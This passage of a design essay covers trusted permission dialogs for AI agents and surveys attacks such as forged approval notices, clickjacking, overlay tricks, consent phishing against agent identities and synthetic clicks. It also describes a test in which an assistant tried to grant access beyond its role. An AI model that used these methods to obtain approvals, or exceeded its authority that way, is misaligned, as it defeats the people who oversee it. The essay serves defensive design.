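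Terminals treat certain characters as instructions to move the cursor, erase a line or switch colours, so the agent's output could overwrite the host's question. The host should pass on only ordinary characters and line breaks, and show everything else as a visible code, including invisible characters and those that reverse the direction of text. Removing only the sequences known to be dangerous is less reliable, because terminals support different instructions and a list of dangerous ones may be incomplete.

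Some commands need these instructions, for example to show a progress bar or run a text editor. The host can give each command a virtual terminal, work out what that terminal would display and copy the result into the agent's area. Any instruction to move the cursor then applies only inside the virtual terminal. The command must have no access to the real terminal, or it could write there directly and bypass the filter.

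Chat windows usually turn markup into formatted text, which an agent could use to imitate an approval button. The host should allow a short list of formats, such as bold text and lists, and display all other markup as plain characters. It should show the full address of every link, because a link can lead to a page that asks for a password. Images need a visible frame with the agent's name, because an agent could send a picture of the host's approval card. The frame only labels the image, so protection still depends mostly on the rule about where an answer counts.

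These measures help when an attacker has misled the agent's model. They fail if a malicious add-on has taken over the host program, which draws both areas and receives the answer. The question then has to appear outside the program, in an operating-system dialog or on the taxpayer's phone. An agent on a remote server may have neither. In that case, the user can open a second connection under a different account and run a command that lists the requests waiting for approval. This resembles a secure attention key because the user opens the trusted channel. If the agent has forged a notice about a request, that request won't be on the list.

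In the tax example, the chat would show only a notice that a message is waiting for approval on the taxpayer's phone. A compromised agent can write the same notice at any time, but the taxpayer then finds nothing on the phone to approve. The gateway holds the mail password, so the taxpayer should enter it only once, directly on the gateway, before the agent first runs. The set-up screen should state that no genuine prompt will require the password during a task.

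## Naming the right requester

A prompt on a trusted screen is genuine, but the name in it can still be wrong. Until May 2025, a program on a Mac could make macOS show a request for microphone access in the name of Voice Memos, Apple's recording app. If the user clicked "Allow", the program that triggered the request got the access. macOS itself drew the dialog, so defences against imitation dialogs would not have helped.

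### One name on the screen, another in the record

wts.dev's *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?*, written by the person who found the flaw, explains how this happened. A macOS service receives requests for privacy permissions, shows the dialogs and records the answers in a database. For most permissions, the record needs only the program, the permission and the answer. Permission to control another program also needs the name of the program to be controlled, so Apple handled these requests in a separate part of the service. That part accepted two descriptions of the requester. It used one to find the name for the dialog and the other to decide which program to record as having the permission, and it never checked that they matched.

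The flaw, CVE-2025-31250, also let an attacker request the camera, the microphone and several other permissions, because the service accepted requests that named no program to control. An attacker could request access to particular folders too, but this was less useful because macOS has further protections for files. The user still had to click "Allow", but a program on a Mac can often see which app is in front, so it could wait until the user opened Voice Memos and make the request then.

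INCIBE's *CVE-2025-31250* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.5 out of 10. Apple fixed it in macOS Sequoia 15.5 but not in the updates it released the same day for two older versions, Ventura 13.7.6 and Sonoma 14.7.6. The finder found that the attack still worked on Sonoma 14.7.6, and Apple then confirmed that it would not patch either older version.

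The person who found the flaw had suggested that macOS check whether both descriptions referred to the same app. That would have stopped this attack, but a mediator for agents can avoid the problem by having only one description. The name on the screen and the recipient of the grant must come from one verified identity. When a request arrives, the mediator ignores any name in it. It queries the operating system for the process at the other end of the connection, finds that process in its own list of installed agents and displays the name from the list. If the person agrees, the mediator returns a capability over the same connection, so the access can't go to anyone else.

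The mediator can also show a short notice after each grant, such as "Tax Agent can now read Receipts", using the name from the stored grant. wts.dev similarly suggests that macOS security software could watch the permission database and tell users which program they had just approved. The notice comes too late to prevent the access, but it lets the taxpayer spot a mistake.

A verified name can also be too broad. If someone starts an agent from the Mac's Terminal app, macOS normally asks for permission in Terminal's name, and the answer also applies to other commands run there. Similarly, an answer given for an agent also applies to any add-ons that run inside its process. The dialog should name the smallest unit the mediator can isolate. If that unit is the whole agent, the dialog should say "Tax Agent and all its add-ons".

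### Real pages, hostile requesters

Sometimes a permission dialog names the requester accurately, but the requester is an attacker. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to an account without giving it their password. The service shows a consent page, and if the user agrees, it issues the program a token that works as a key to the account. Microsoft's *Defending against evolving identity attack techniques* (2025) describes consent phishing, in which attackers email people a link to a real consent page, at its real address, where a malicious program requests access.

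Attackers can choose a name that people trust. Proofpoint's *Email Account Threats* (2025) reports email campaigns that impersonated more than 50 applications. A mediator can make impersonation harder if it lets the taxpayer name each agent at installation and shows only that name in later dialogs. A new program can also use the name "Tax Agent", but the mediator would show it as a program the taxpayer has never used.

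The largest recent campaign used device-code phishing, a related method that Microsoft treats separately. Some devices, such as televisions, have no convenient way to enter a password, so they show a short code that the owner types into a web page on a phone or computer to sign the device in. In the attack, the criminal starts the sign-in and gets the code. The victim follows a link in an email about, say, a construction bid, and reads that they need to enter the code to open the document. They enter it on Microsoft's real page and complete any second security step. Microsoft then issues the tokens to the criminal's session.

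Huntress, a security company, traced one such campaign to EvilTokens, a service that sells phishing tools to other criminals. EvilTokens made its first public post on 16 February 2026. By 20 March, Huntress had found the campaign targeting accounts at more than 340 organisations in five countries. That count comes from Huntress's monitoring alone, and CyberScoop reports that researchers thought the total could be in the thousands. The tokens kept working after a password reset, and those used to obtain new tokens could last up to 90 days.

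In its report on the campaign, Microsoft explains that a device-code sign-in does not firmly tie the requesting session to the person who approves the request. Microsoft's page asks users to confirm that they are signing in to the app they expect, but the app's name doesn't show whose computer it is running on. Microsoft recommends that organisations block this kind of sign-in wherever they can.

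Approving an agent's requests on a phone creates the same gap, because the request starts on one machine and the answer comes from another. If an attacker could send requests to the taxpayer's gateway from elsewhere and label them as the tax agent's, the phone would show a genuine card, and the taxpayer might approve it. The gateway should therefore accept requests only from a sandbox that the taxpayer paired with it during set-up, and each card should name the task the taxpayer started. Any digits the taxpayer copies must come from the mediator's own display, not from a web page like the ones that gave EvilTokens victims their codes.

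### When the requester is an agent

Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (November 2026) applied consent phishing to AI agents using Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organisations. An organisation can give each agent its own Entra identity, created from a template called a blueprint. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that the blueprint holds the login credentials, while the individual agent identities hold the permissions.

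IlSoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio* describes how an attacker prepares a hostile blueprint in their own organisation and persuades an employee or administrator elsewhere to approve it through a consent link. That approval lets the attacker create up to 250 agent identities from a single blueprint inside the victim's organisation and log in as them with credentials the attacker already holds. The new identities can inherit permissions from the blueprint, and in Proofpoint's tests some of these permissions didn't appear in Microsoft's administration portal. *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents to get access* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributes the technique to criminals in its title, but IlSoftware.it describes it as a proof of concept, not an observed campaign.

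Approving a blueprint lets its owner create many agents, though the person approving it may think they are admitting only one. The dialog should therefore show which organisation controls the credentials and whether it can create more agents later. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) adds that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can get access to all the agents made from it, including those in other organisations. A valid login as one of these agents therefore proves only that somebody held a valid credential for its blueprint.

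Organisations can leave such decisions to administrators. In 2025, Microsoft began requiring an administrator's consent by default before third-party apps could get access, which Proofpoint expected to hamper attackers. Attackers then have fewer people to deceive, but each administrator can grant more access. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish using Microsoft Copilot Studio as a wrapper* (2025) shows how an attacker could lead people to a consent request through a chatbot hosted at a genuine Microsoft address. Datadog notes that employees could still approve some internal apps, and that certain administrators could approve any app's request to act on a user's behalf.

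### Five things a request should identify

An ordinary app usually requests permission for itself, but an agent may be working for one of several people, using someone else's tool or repeating what another agent told it. The taxpayer therefore can't tell from the agent's name alone who is behind a request. The table below assumes that the mediator starts each agent in its own sandbox and controls all its connections.

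| What the request should identify | What the mediator can verify | What is only the agent's claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Which installed program is asking, and in which sandbox | That it is following the person's instructions and not an attacker's |
| The person it acts for | Who signed in and started the task | That this person wants this particular request |
| The tool server involved | The address the mediator connected to, or the local program it started | What the server does with the data |
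| A second agent that passed the request on | Which agent sent it, if each agent has its own connection | The part played by any agent outside the mediator's control |
| What prompted the request | The task as the person wrote it, and what the agent has read since | Which of these led to the request, and why |

The requester's identity must come from a sign-in that the agent can't alter. This matters most where several people share an agent. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a company assistant that uses a shared administrator account to arrange access to a dashboard. The log shows the administrator's account making the change, so nobody can later tell which employee asked for it or whether anyone approved it. The article recommends OAuth Token Exchange, an existing standard that lets an agent act for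 a person under the agent's own identity and records both identities. An accounting firm could see which employee its tax agent was acting for when it opened a client's file.

When a tool server requests access, the mediator should display a name from the mediator's own list, because a server can call itself anything. The article recommends that systems use fixed identifiers internally, because these stay accurate when a display name changes. The mediator can show the taxpayer a readable name and use the identifier to decide which server gets access. If a known name appears at a new address, the mediator should treat the server as new.

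A second agent is harder to identify. Suppose the tax agent hands blurred receipts to an agent that reads handwriting, which then needs a second folder. If the handwriting agent sends its request through the tax agent, the mediator can identify only the tax agent. A compromised tax agent could hide the handwriting agent's role, or invent one to make a request look more plausible. The mediator can prevent this by starting the handwriting agent itself, recording which agent requested it, and giving it a separate connection for its own requests. The dialog can then show "Handwriting Reader, started by Tax Agent". Commercial products have begun to cover such sub-agents. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes a gateway that applies a company's access policies to the sub-agents that coding agents start, and sends sensitive requests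 to a human supervisor.

If the handwriting agent runs on another company's computers, it can sign its requests, so the tax agent can't change them unnoticed. The tax agent can still withhold a signed request and make the same request in its own name. Another agent may therefore have been involved even when its signature is missing.

The mediator can verify least about what prompted a request. It has the taxpayer's instructions from the task box and a record of the files and web pages the agent has opened since. But nobody can reliably tell from outside the model which sentence led to the request, and an attacker may also have supplied the agent's explanation. Often the most useful fact to show in the dialog is whether the agent has read anything from an outsider since the task began. The full list of files and pages can go behind a "Details" button, since people stop reading long prompts.

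Even when all five are correct, a known requester can turn hostile after it gets access. A Hacker News article contributed by a security vendor describes a 2025 incident in which attackers compromised a connector made by Salesloft-Drift and reached more than 700 organisations' Salesforce accounts with tokens that customers had legitimately approved. A better consent dialog would not have protected these customers, because they had approved the right company, but a narrower grant with an end date would have limited the damage.

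### Two dialogs for the receipts folder

Some of the taxpayer's receipts are in foreign currencies, and the tax agent uses a currency-conversion add-on called RateHelper. RateHelper runs in its own sandbox and asks for the whole receipts folder. A mediator that copies the requester's name and reason from the request might show this:

> **Tax Agent** would like to read "Receipts" to convert foreign amounts for your tax return.
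>
> Don't allow / Allow

The taxpayer has already given the tax agent access to this folder, so the question looks like a harmless repeat. If they click "Allow", RateHelper, a program whose name they have not seen, gets the access. This is the same flaw as the one in macOS, but with an add-on instead of an app.

A mediator that uses its own records can show this instead:

> **RateHelper** wants to read every file in "Receipts".
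>
> You have not given RateHelper access to any files before. Its publisher is unknown.
>
> Asking through: Tax Agent, for your task "Prepare my 2025 tax return"
>
> Since you started this task, Tax Agent has read 14 files from other people.
>
> Reason given by RateHelper, not checked: "Needed to convert foreign amounts."
>
> Don't allow / Allow

Only the quoted reason comes from the requester. The mediator limits it to one line of plain text and puts it last, so RateHelper can't use it to add a false publisher or a second task. The taxpayer may well wonder why a currency converter needs whole receipts, and refuse. The tax agent can then send RateHelper only the amounts, dates and currencies.

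A compromised tax agent already has access to the folder, so it could skip this dialog by copying the receipts into a message to RateHelper. The mediator therefore has to carry the messages between the two. It can allow the tax agent to send RateHelper only a form with fields for an amount, a date and a currency, which leaves no room for a whole receipt.

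## Making sure that a person gave the answer

Even if the taxpayer reads RateHelper's dialog and decides to refuse, the computer may still receive a click on "Allow". An attacker can trick the taxpayer into clicking the button unknowingly, or a program can generate the click. These failures need separate defences, because a system that accepts only real mouse clicks still accepts one from a person who thought they were clicking something else.

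### How people click without knowing it

Researchers speak of clickjacking when an attacker gets someone to press a genuine button unknowingly, and often of tapjacking when it happens on a phone. Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012), in *Clickjacking*, trace these attacks to a single cause, which is that the person sees the button out of context or doesn't see it at all. Applied to RateHelper's dialog, the main methods are:

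- Hidden target. The attacker makes the dialog transparent, or covers it with a picture that lets clicks through. The taxpayer clicks "Next page" and presses "Allow".
- Covered text. The button stays visible, but the attacker covers the words around it, so that "wants to read every file" becomes "Update exchange rates?".
- False pointer. The attacker hides the real pointer and draws another one some distance away. The taxpayer steers the drawn pointer to a harmless link while the real one is over "Allow".
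- Badly timed click. The dialog appears under the pointer just as the taxpayer is about to click something else. People need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on the screen, so they can't stop in time.

The first two are overlay attacks, which cover or disguise a genuine dialog.

Huang and colleagues tested such attacks on 2,064 people who had signed up for a one-minute online task. In the false-pointer attack, the page hid the real pointer and played a loud video advertisement beside a "skip this ad" link. Anyone who clicked the link with the false pointer was actually clicking "Allow" on a request for their webcam, and 31 of 72 people did so. Only about half of a comparison group without the attack tried to skip the video, so the researchers estimate that the attack worked on 84% of those who tried. When they stopped the page from hiding the real pointer, the attack still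 worked on 12 of 72. Freezing everything else on the screen once the real pointer came within 20 pixels of the request reduced this to 3 of 72, about the same share as clicked "Allow" with no attack.

In one experiment, an attack used a double-click to trick people into granting a permission. After the first click, a Google page asking for access to the person's account opened under the pointer, and 43 of 90 people approved the request with the second. Google had already blocked other sites from embedding this page, which is the usual defence against hidden targets, but the attack opened it in a separate window. When the page ignored clicks for the first quarter of a second after it appeared, the attack worked on 2 of 91 people. It worked on none of 88 when the page ignored clicks until the pointer had left it and come back.

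The third experiment was a game with a $100 prize, in which people clicked buttons as fast as they could. The researchers suspected that such a game could train people to ignore what a button normally means. When the next target was a Facebook "Like" button, 83 of 84 people clicked it, and 69 of 71 clicked a webcam "Allow" button shown the same way. To find the clicks that people hadn't intended, the researchers counted only those made the first time the pointer entered the button. With a false pointer and careful timing, 78 of 84 people made such a click. A combination of the earlier defences reduced this to 12 of 73, and ignoring clicks for half a second after the pointer entered reduced it to 3 of 73. Even then, 45 of the 73 eventually clicked. They had had time to see the button, and many probably wanted to get on with the game.

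A permission dialog on a desktop can use the same defences. It should accept a click only after the pointer has moved in from outside and stayed for half a second, and it should have a margin of at least 20 pixels around it. On a touch screen, which has no pointer, the half-second has to start when the dialog becomes fully visible. Most of the people in these experiments were under 35, and older users may need longer. No button should be selected when the dialog opens, because a taxpayer who is typing a letter at that moment could approve the request by pressing the space bar.

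To detect covered or transparent buttons, Huang and colleagues had the browser take a screenshot at the moment of the click, compare it with a clean image of the button, and cancel the click if the two differed. The check took at most about 30 milliseconds. But a fully visible button can still mislead. *Clickjacking Revisited* describes five attacks on human perception that got past a proposed web standard for such checks, with success rates between 20% and 99%. It finds that most of the possible defences are either incomplete or too annoying to use. A small button surrounded by an attacker's page is hard to protect, which is a good reason to give high-stakes permission requests the whole screen.

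### Overlay attacks on Android

Android has had more trouble with overlays than most systems because it lets apps draw over one another. Music players and chat apps use this for floating controls. Android marks each touch that has passed through another app's window so that sensitive buttons can reject it.

In 2017, Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues showed in *Cloak and Dagger* that an app could get around Android's check for covered buttons by leaving holes in its overlay. They gave 20 people a phone with an app that looked like a short tutorial, with the buttons "Start Tutorial", "Next" and "OK". Each button was really part of Android's settings, showing through a hole in a window that covered everything else. Nothing covered the buttons, so the touches passed the check. The three taps switched on the accessibility service, which lets an app read the screen and press buttons for people with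 disabilities. While the participants watched a 20-second video, the app used the service to install a second app with every permission enabled.

None of the 20 participants suspected an attack, even after the researchers told them the app was malicious and let them examine the phone. The group was small and came from the university's own staff and students, but they could compare the app with a harmless version, which real victims wouldn't have.

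The attack needed an app that could both draw over other apps and press buttons. An app that can only draw over others can't detect when the person has tapped, and one that can only press buttons does so where the person can see it. With both abilities, an app can show people what they expect to see while it does something else underneath.

Google has since closed many of these gaps. Since Android 6, users have had to explicitly grant an app the right to draw over other apps, according to Android Developers, Google's guide for app developers. However, Fratantonio and colleagues found that apps from Google's own store received this right automatically. Since Android 12, an app can hide other apps' overlays while its own window is open. Android 12 also blocks many touches that pass through another app's window, but treats windows drawn by an accessibility service as trusted, according to a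 post on the programming site SegmentFault. Android Developers still lists no default protection for a dialog whose text is covered but whose button is not, so the app has to check for this itself.

Researchers have found other ways to disguise a dialog. Later in 2017, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an overlay attack from "toasts", the short messages that appear at the bottom of the screen. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no overlay and instead uses the animation that plays when one screen replaces another. An app with no permissions opens a real permission dialog, but chooses an animation that keeps it almost invisible. The person still sees the app and tries to tap it, but the dialog receives the tap. Checks for overlays don't detect the attack because nothing covers the dialog.

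TapTrap worked on Android 15 and could lead someone to wipe their phone. All 20 people in a user study missed at least one version of it. Of 99,705 apps from Google's store, 76.3% were vulnerable, but Beer and colleagues found none that used the attack. TU Wien, the university where most of the team works, reports that Chrome, Firefox and the security-focused Android variant GrapheneOS had fixed the problem, and that other users could protect themselves by turning off animations. The researchers say Google's December 2025 update fixed Android itself. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Bulletin* (2025) gives 5 December as the patch level that covers every flaw on its list, so phones with older patches may still be vulnerable.

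A mediator that draws its dialogs through the operating system can avoid this series of repairs by checking how its dialog appeared on the screen instead of looking for known tricks. It would accept a touch only if the dialog had been displayed at full size, fully opaque and motionless for the whole waiting period. That rule would have stopped the toasts, the animation and the overlay with holes, provided it covered the whole dialog and not just the button.

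### Clicks that no person made

Programs can also generate mouse and keyboard events. This synthetic input is useful for automated testing and for software that helps people who can't hold a mouse, but it is also a simple way to get past a permission dialog. In Objective-See's *Synthetic Reality* (2018), the Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle lists malicious programs that used it. One from 2011 approved its own request to read the user's stored passwords. Another found the position of the "Allow" button in a browser's warning and clicked it to install an unwanted extension.

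Apple responded by checking where an event came from. Each event carries the number of the process that sent it, and protected dialogs ignored clicks unless they came from the operating system, from the dialog itself or from a program that the user had approved for this purpose. Wardle found three weaknesses in the version of macOS current at the time:

- Some dialogs had no protection. Requests for the user's location, contacts and calendar accepted any program's click.
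- macOS has a feature called Mouse Keys, which lets people click by pressing a key. A program could switch it on and generate the key press, and macOS turned this into a click of its own. Protected dialogs accepted the click because the system had sent it.
- If a program sent two "button down" events in a row, macOS changed the second into "button up" and recorded itself as the sender. Wardle discovered this by accident, through a copying mistake in his own code. It was enough to approve the loading of new code into the kernel.

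In the last two cases, macOS behaved like Hardy's compiler. It acted on an untrusted program's request and gave the result its own authority. To tell whether a click is real, a system therefore has to record the click's origin at the device driver and keep that record each time it converts the event into another kind.

Wardle points out that a program can keep users from noticing a pointer that moves by itself. It can wait until nobody has touched the computer for a while, then turn the screen's brightness down to zero. Dialogs still work at that brightness, so a mediator should refuse approvals when the display is that dim.

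Apple fixed the Mouse Keys problem with an update. The next version of macOS, Mojave, ignored synthetic input everywhere unless the user had given the program permission to generate it. Wardle thought this was the right approach, although it would break many legitimate programs.

### When using the pointer is the agent's job

Many agents now operate a desktop as a person would. They take a screenshot, decide what to do, and then click or type. On a Mac, they need the same permission that exempts a program from Mojave's rule. They can see the screen, open windows and press buttons, so they also have both abilities that Fratantonio and colleagues combined in their attack.

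Even without an attacker's help, an agent working through a tax form may treat a permission dialog as one more obstacle to click through. The Biometric Update article on agents' authority describes a test in which an assistant learned of a deadline and tried to grant someone access directly, although its job was only to file a request. The application rejected the change because it could tell the assistant from an administrator. A permission dialog likewise needs to tell the agent from the taxpayer.

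The systems that people use today offer several ways to do this, each with a gap that matters for agents.

Windows gives every program an integrity level and blocks programs from sending input to the windows of programs at a higher level. A mediator that runs at a higher level than the agent is therefore safe from the agent's clicks. Windows makes an exception for signed accessibility programs that request it. Some developers may be tempted to use this exception so that their agent can control every window, but the agent could then control the mediator too.

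Browsers mark whether an event is genuine or was created by a page's own scripts, so a page can ignore the scripted ones. But when an agent drives the browser through an automation tool, the browser itself produces the click and marks it as genuine. No permission request for the agent should therefore rely on this mark as proof that a person clicked.

The cleanest solution is to run the agent in a virtual machine with its own desktop, pointer and keyboard. The agent's clicks can't leave the virtual machine, and the mediator shows its permission dialogs outside it. Inside the virtual machine, the agent's input appears to come from real hardware, so there is no way to tell whether the agent or a person clicked a dialog shown there. The drawback is that the agent can use only the programs installed in the virtual machine.

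Strict rules against synthetic input also shut out people who depend on it. Someone who controls a computer by voice or through an on-screen keyboard produces clicks with software, and so does a taxpayer who connects to the office computer from home. Recent changes to Android address part of this problem. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* reported in March 2026 that users who turn on Advanced Protection, an optional high-security mode, can no longer give apps access to the accessibility service unless those apps are classified as accessibility tools. Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announces warnings for everyone else when an app misuses accessibility overlays. A mediator could similarly accept input from a screen reader or voice-control program that the user had registered, as long as the agent can't control that program.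 If the mediator can't be sure of this, it should offer another way to confirm.

### Buttons that belong to the system

In 2012, Roesner and colleagues proposed permission gadgets to remove the need for a separate question. One press on a camera button, for example, both takes the picture and permits the application to have it. The operating system receives the press, so the application can't fake one.

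This only works if a person really pressed the button and meant to. The button sits inside an application that may be hostile and that controls everything around the button. Huang and colleagues note that the original design handled hidden buttons and badly timed clicks but not fake pointers, so it would need their defences too.

Google has been building something similar into Chrome. A page can include a permission element, for example for the user's location, but the browser supplies its wording and icon. Chrome limits how far the page can restyle the element, so the page can't make the text invisible. The element also stops working for a moment after it appears or moves, and whenever something covers it. When the user presses it, Chrome takes that as a sign that they want the feature and shows its own prompt, which makes sense to them because they have just asked for it. Roesner's design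 saves that extra step, but in Chrome's, one stolen click isn't enough to grant access.

System-owned buttons suit actions that the person starts. The mediator could place its own "Send" button under the draft in the tax agent's window, and the taxpayer would press it after reading the message. These buttons are less useful when the agent asks for something in the middle of a job, since the taxpayer has no reason to look for one. On a desktop that the agent operates, the system must also reject the agent's clicks on the button.

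### Confirmations the agent can't produce

Biometric Update's article recommends that high-risk requests require something the agent can't supply, such as a passkey or a biometric check that detects a living person. For routine requests, it suggests that a signed-in session may be enough. That may work for a company assistant that runs on a server, but it is too weak for an agent that operates the taxpayer's own browser, because that agent works inside the signed-in session.

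To confirm with a passkey, the mediator sends a random number to the device that holds the key. The device asks for a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN, and then signs the number together with a note of whether it checked the person's identity or only registered a touch. The mediator verifies the signature. An agent can start this process, but it has no finger to put on the sensor. Three details can still spoil it:

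- Many devices accept a password or PIN when the fingerprint fails. An agent that has seen the taxpayer type it can enter it too. The mediator should demand the fingerprint alone, or a touch on a separate security key.
- Some passkeys are stored in a password manager, which may unlock once for the whole day and then need only a click. The agent can supply that click.
- The agent may be able to add a passkey of its own. Adding one should require a confirmation with an existing passkey.

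A phone provides the same separation if the agent can't operate it. An Android approval app should also protect itself against other apps on the phone. Android Developers' *Enhancing Android security* describes one setting that rejects touches that come through an overlay and another that hides sensitive parts of the screen from accessibility services that aren't genuine accessibility tools.

Some hardware can protect the answer even when an attacker controls the operating system. Android Protected Confirmation, which Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018, uses a small, separate system inside the phone's processor. This system takes over the screen, shows a short text, waits for the user to press a physical button, and then signs the text. Android can't press the button or change what the screen shows. For the tax agent, the gateway could send "Send 1 message to your accountant" and check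 the signature that comes back. But phone makers choose whether to support the feature, so an app has to check whether each phone has it and offer another kind of confirmation if it doesn't. An attacker who controls Android could falsely claim that the phone lacks the feature. The gateway should therefore record during set-up which phones have it, and not accept a weaker confirmation from those phones later.

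Zhou, Gligor and colleagues built a comparable system for ordinary PCs in 2012, in *Building Verifiable Trusted Path on Commodity x86 Computers*. A small hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system, takes the keyboard and screen away from the operating system and connects them directly to one trusted program. The PC's security chip signs a report of which hypervisor and program are running, and the user verifies the report with a simple hand-held device. The device holds no secrets, so losing it isn't a security risk. The user can therefore know that the path is in place before relying on it, which most trusted paths don't allow. The system remains a research design, though, and a developer of agent tools can't add a hypervisor to customers' computers.

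The table compares these methods for an agent that controls the pointer and keyboard of the taxpayer's desktop but not the operating system.

| How the person answers | What the agent can do | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Click in an ordinary window | Click for the person | Nothing |
| Click in a dialog that rejects synthetic input | Try to trick the person into clicking | Someone used the real mouse |
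| Touch on a security key | Start a request and choose its moment | Someone was at the key |
| Fingerprint on the same computer | Start a request and choose its moment | An enrolled person was at the sensor |
| Approval on a phone | Send requests to it | Someone with access to the phone answered |
| Android Protected Confirmation | Send requests to it | Someone pressed the phone's button while it displayed the signed text |

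### What a fingerprint leaves out

A fingerprint reader has no screen. It can establish that the right person touched it at a certain time, but not what was on the display or what that person thought they were agreeing to.

Suppose the taxpayer is signing in to their bank, which asks for a fingerprint. A compromised agent sees the bank's page on the screen and asks the mediator to send its message at the same moment. A second fingerprint request appears, and the taxpayer touches the sensor again, assuming that the bank wants another try. The touch produces a genuine signature, but it approves a message the taxpayer never read. It plays the same role as the second click in the double-click attack.

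The defences are similar too. The mediator can wait until no other program is using the sensor, and switch it on only after its own dialog has been visible for a while. It can also require a separate gesture for the agent's requests. If the taxpayer uses one security key only for approvals, never to sign in, a touch on that key is hard to confuse with anything else.

The mediator can limit the approval to one message by replacing the random number with one that it calculates from the exact message and a fresh random value. The passkey's signature then can't approve any other message, but it still doesn't show what the taxpayer saw. If the dialog displayed the accountant's address while the message was going to the attacker, the mediator would have a valid signature on the attacker's message. Biometric Update's article advises keeping a record of what the person saw and treating the approval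 as covering only that. The record is useful, but it is only as reliable as the component that composed the dialog.

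## Showing the real action and executing only that one

The taxpayer's passkey can sign one message while the dialog describes a different one. Designers of electronic signatures have tried to prevent this mismatch since the 1990s, when Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen summed up the goal as "what you see is what you sign". The signer should see the true content, and nobody should be able to give it another meaning later.

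### Signing what nobody can see

A digital signature proves that someone used a particular private key on a particular set of bits. In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh point out that its security also depends on the computer that runs the signing program. An attacker who tampers with that computer can make someone appear liable for a document they never agreed to. In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the slogan "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) "intrinsically wrong", because signers see only one possible representation of the bits. The same file can look different on two computers, for example if their fonts draw the characters differently.

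The tax agent's attachment has this problem too. If it is a PDF with hidden text, the taxpayer and the accountant's software may read different things. The gateway can prevent this by converting each page to an image and sending the accountant the same images it shows the taxpayer. The accountant then can't copy figures out of the file, so a plain-text table may be more practical.

Sometimes the signer's device doesn't show the document. The thesis *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* describes how people in Estonia sign documents online with their identity cards. The website supplies only a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the document that changes if anyone alters it. The card signs the hash, and the signer has to trust the website about which document the hash came from. Approving data without being able to check what it means is called blind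 signing.

### A device with its own screen

Many cryptocurrency owners use a hardware wallet, a small device that stores their private keys and uses them to sign transactions. A computer prepares the transaction, but the device shows the details on its own screen before the owner confirms. *SoK* (2024), a review of cryptocurrency wallets, notes that owners of a device without a screen can't check what they are signing, although one such device sends the details to an app on the owner's phone.

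A wallet with its own screen and buttons can provide a trusted path. *I-HITL* (2026) explains that on some wallets, the chip that protects the keys also controls the touchscreen, so the computer's software can't interfere with either. The owner therefore sees the message that the device will sign.

That protection is of little use if the owner can't understand the message. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the attackers altered the website on which Bybit's staff prepared transactions. The site showed the signers a legitimate transaction, according to an expert in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, but sent their wallets a different one that gave the attackers control of the funds.

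Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what a wallet would have shown for both transactions. The two screens differed, but the important part was a block of data that people can't read. The most telling change was a code for the type of operation, but Bybit had legitimately used the same code in January. The researchers think a simpler system, limited to ordinary transfers, could have given the signers readable messages and might have prevented the theft. Similarly, a mediator for an AI agent can describe "send one email" far more easily than a command line that can do almost anything.

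Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers calculate the transaction's hash on a separate, secure computer and compare every character with the hash shown on the wallet. A mismatch would reveal a swapped transaction even if nobody can read the data. This check may suit a few people moving very large sums, but a taxpayer is unlikely to do it for every email.

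Wallet makers are now trying to make the screen readable. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) argues that engineers built wallet signing for computers to verify, so people often see only fragments, such as an address or an amount. In May 2026, an industry group launched a shared format for plain descriptions of transactions. Bruikman (2026) explains in *Clear Signing* that anyone can submit a description, independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. According to Ledger's *Clear Signing*, the device itself verifies the description, and the transaction stays unchanged.

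An agent's mediator could use reviewed descriptions for tools in the same way. A mail tool's description, for example, would specify which field holds the recipient. The mediator shouldn't use an unreviewed description from the tool's own server, because a hostile server could label the recipient as a reference number.

European payment rules tie the approval code for an online payment to the amount and the payee, Kodathala and colleagues explain. The payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. Those two fields aren't enough for an agent's actions. In a simulation, 20% of attacks got through when the approval card showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% when it showed all the details, including an email's subject, text and any extra recipients.

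### Why an agent is harder than a wallet

In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) applies the signing rule to agents that write and run code, and coins the term Consent Integrity. He sees two differences from a hardware wallet.

A wallet composes its own screen from the transaction it receives, but a coding agent typically tells the person what it is about to do. Because the agent is untrusted, the mediator has to write the description itself, based on the action it intercepts.

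The real action is also hard to read. The operating system receives a low-level event, such as starting a program, writing a file or opening a network connection. An attacker can also encode a command so that the person can't understand it even when the screen shows it exactly. Weng contrasts this with wallets, where a little decoding makes the transaction clear. It may not have been clear to Bybit's signers, who approved a malicious transaction, but a command line certainly allows many more kinds of action than a wallet does.

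Consent Integrity has four conditions:

1. The mediator works out what the person sees from the action itself, never from the agent's description.
2. The display includes every fact that matters for security. Weng lists network connections and their destinations, running downloaded code, reading passwords or keys, irreversible deletion, gaining higher privileges and writing outside the trusted working folder. It must do so even if the agent has disguised the command.
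3. The question and the answer travel over a trusted path.
4. No other action executes under the person's approval.

The definition doesn't require the dialog to name the requester, so a designer has to add that. It also covers only whether the display is accurate, not whether the person will understand it.

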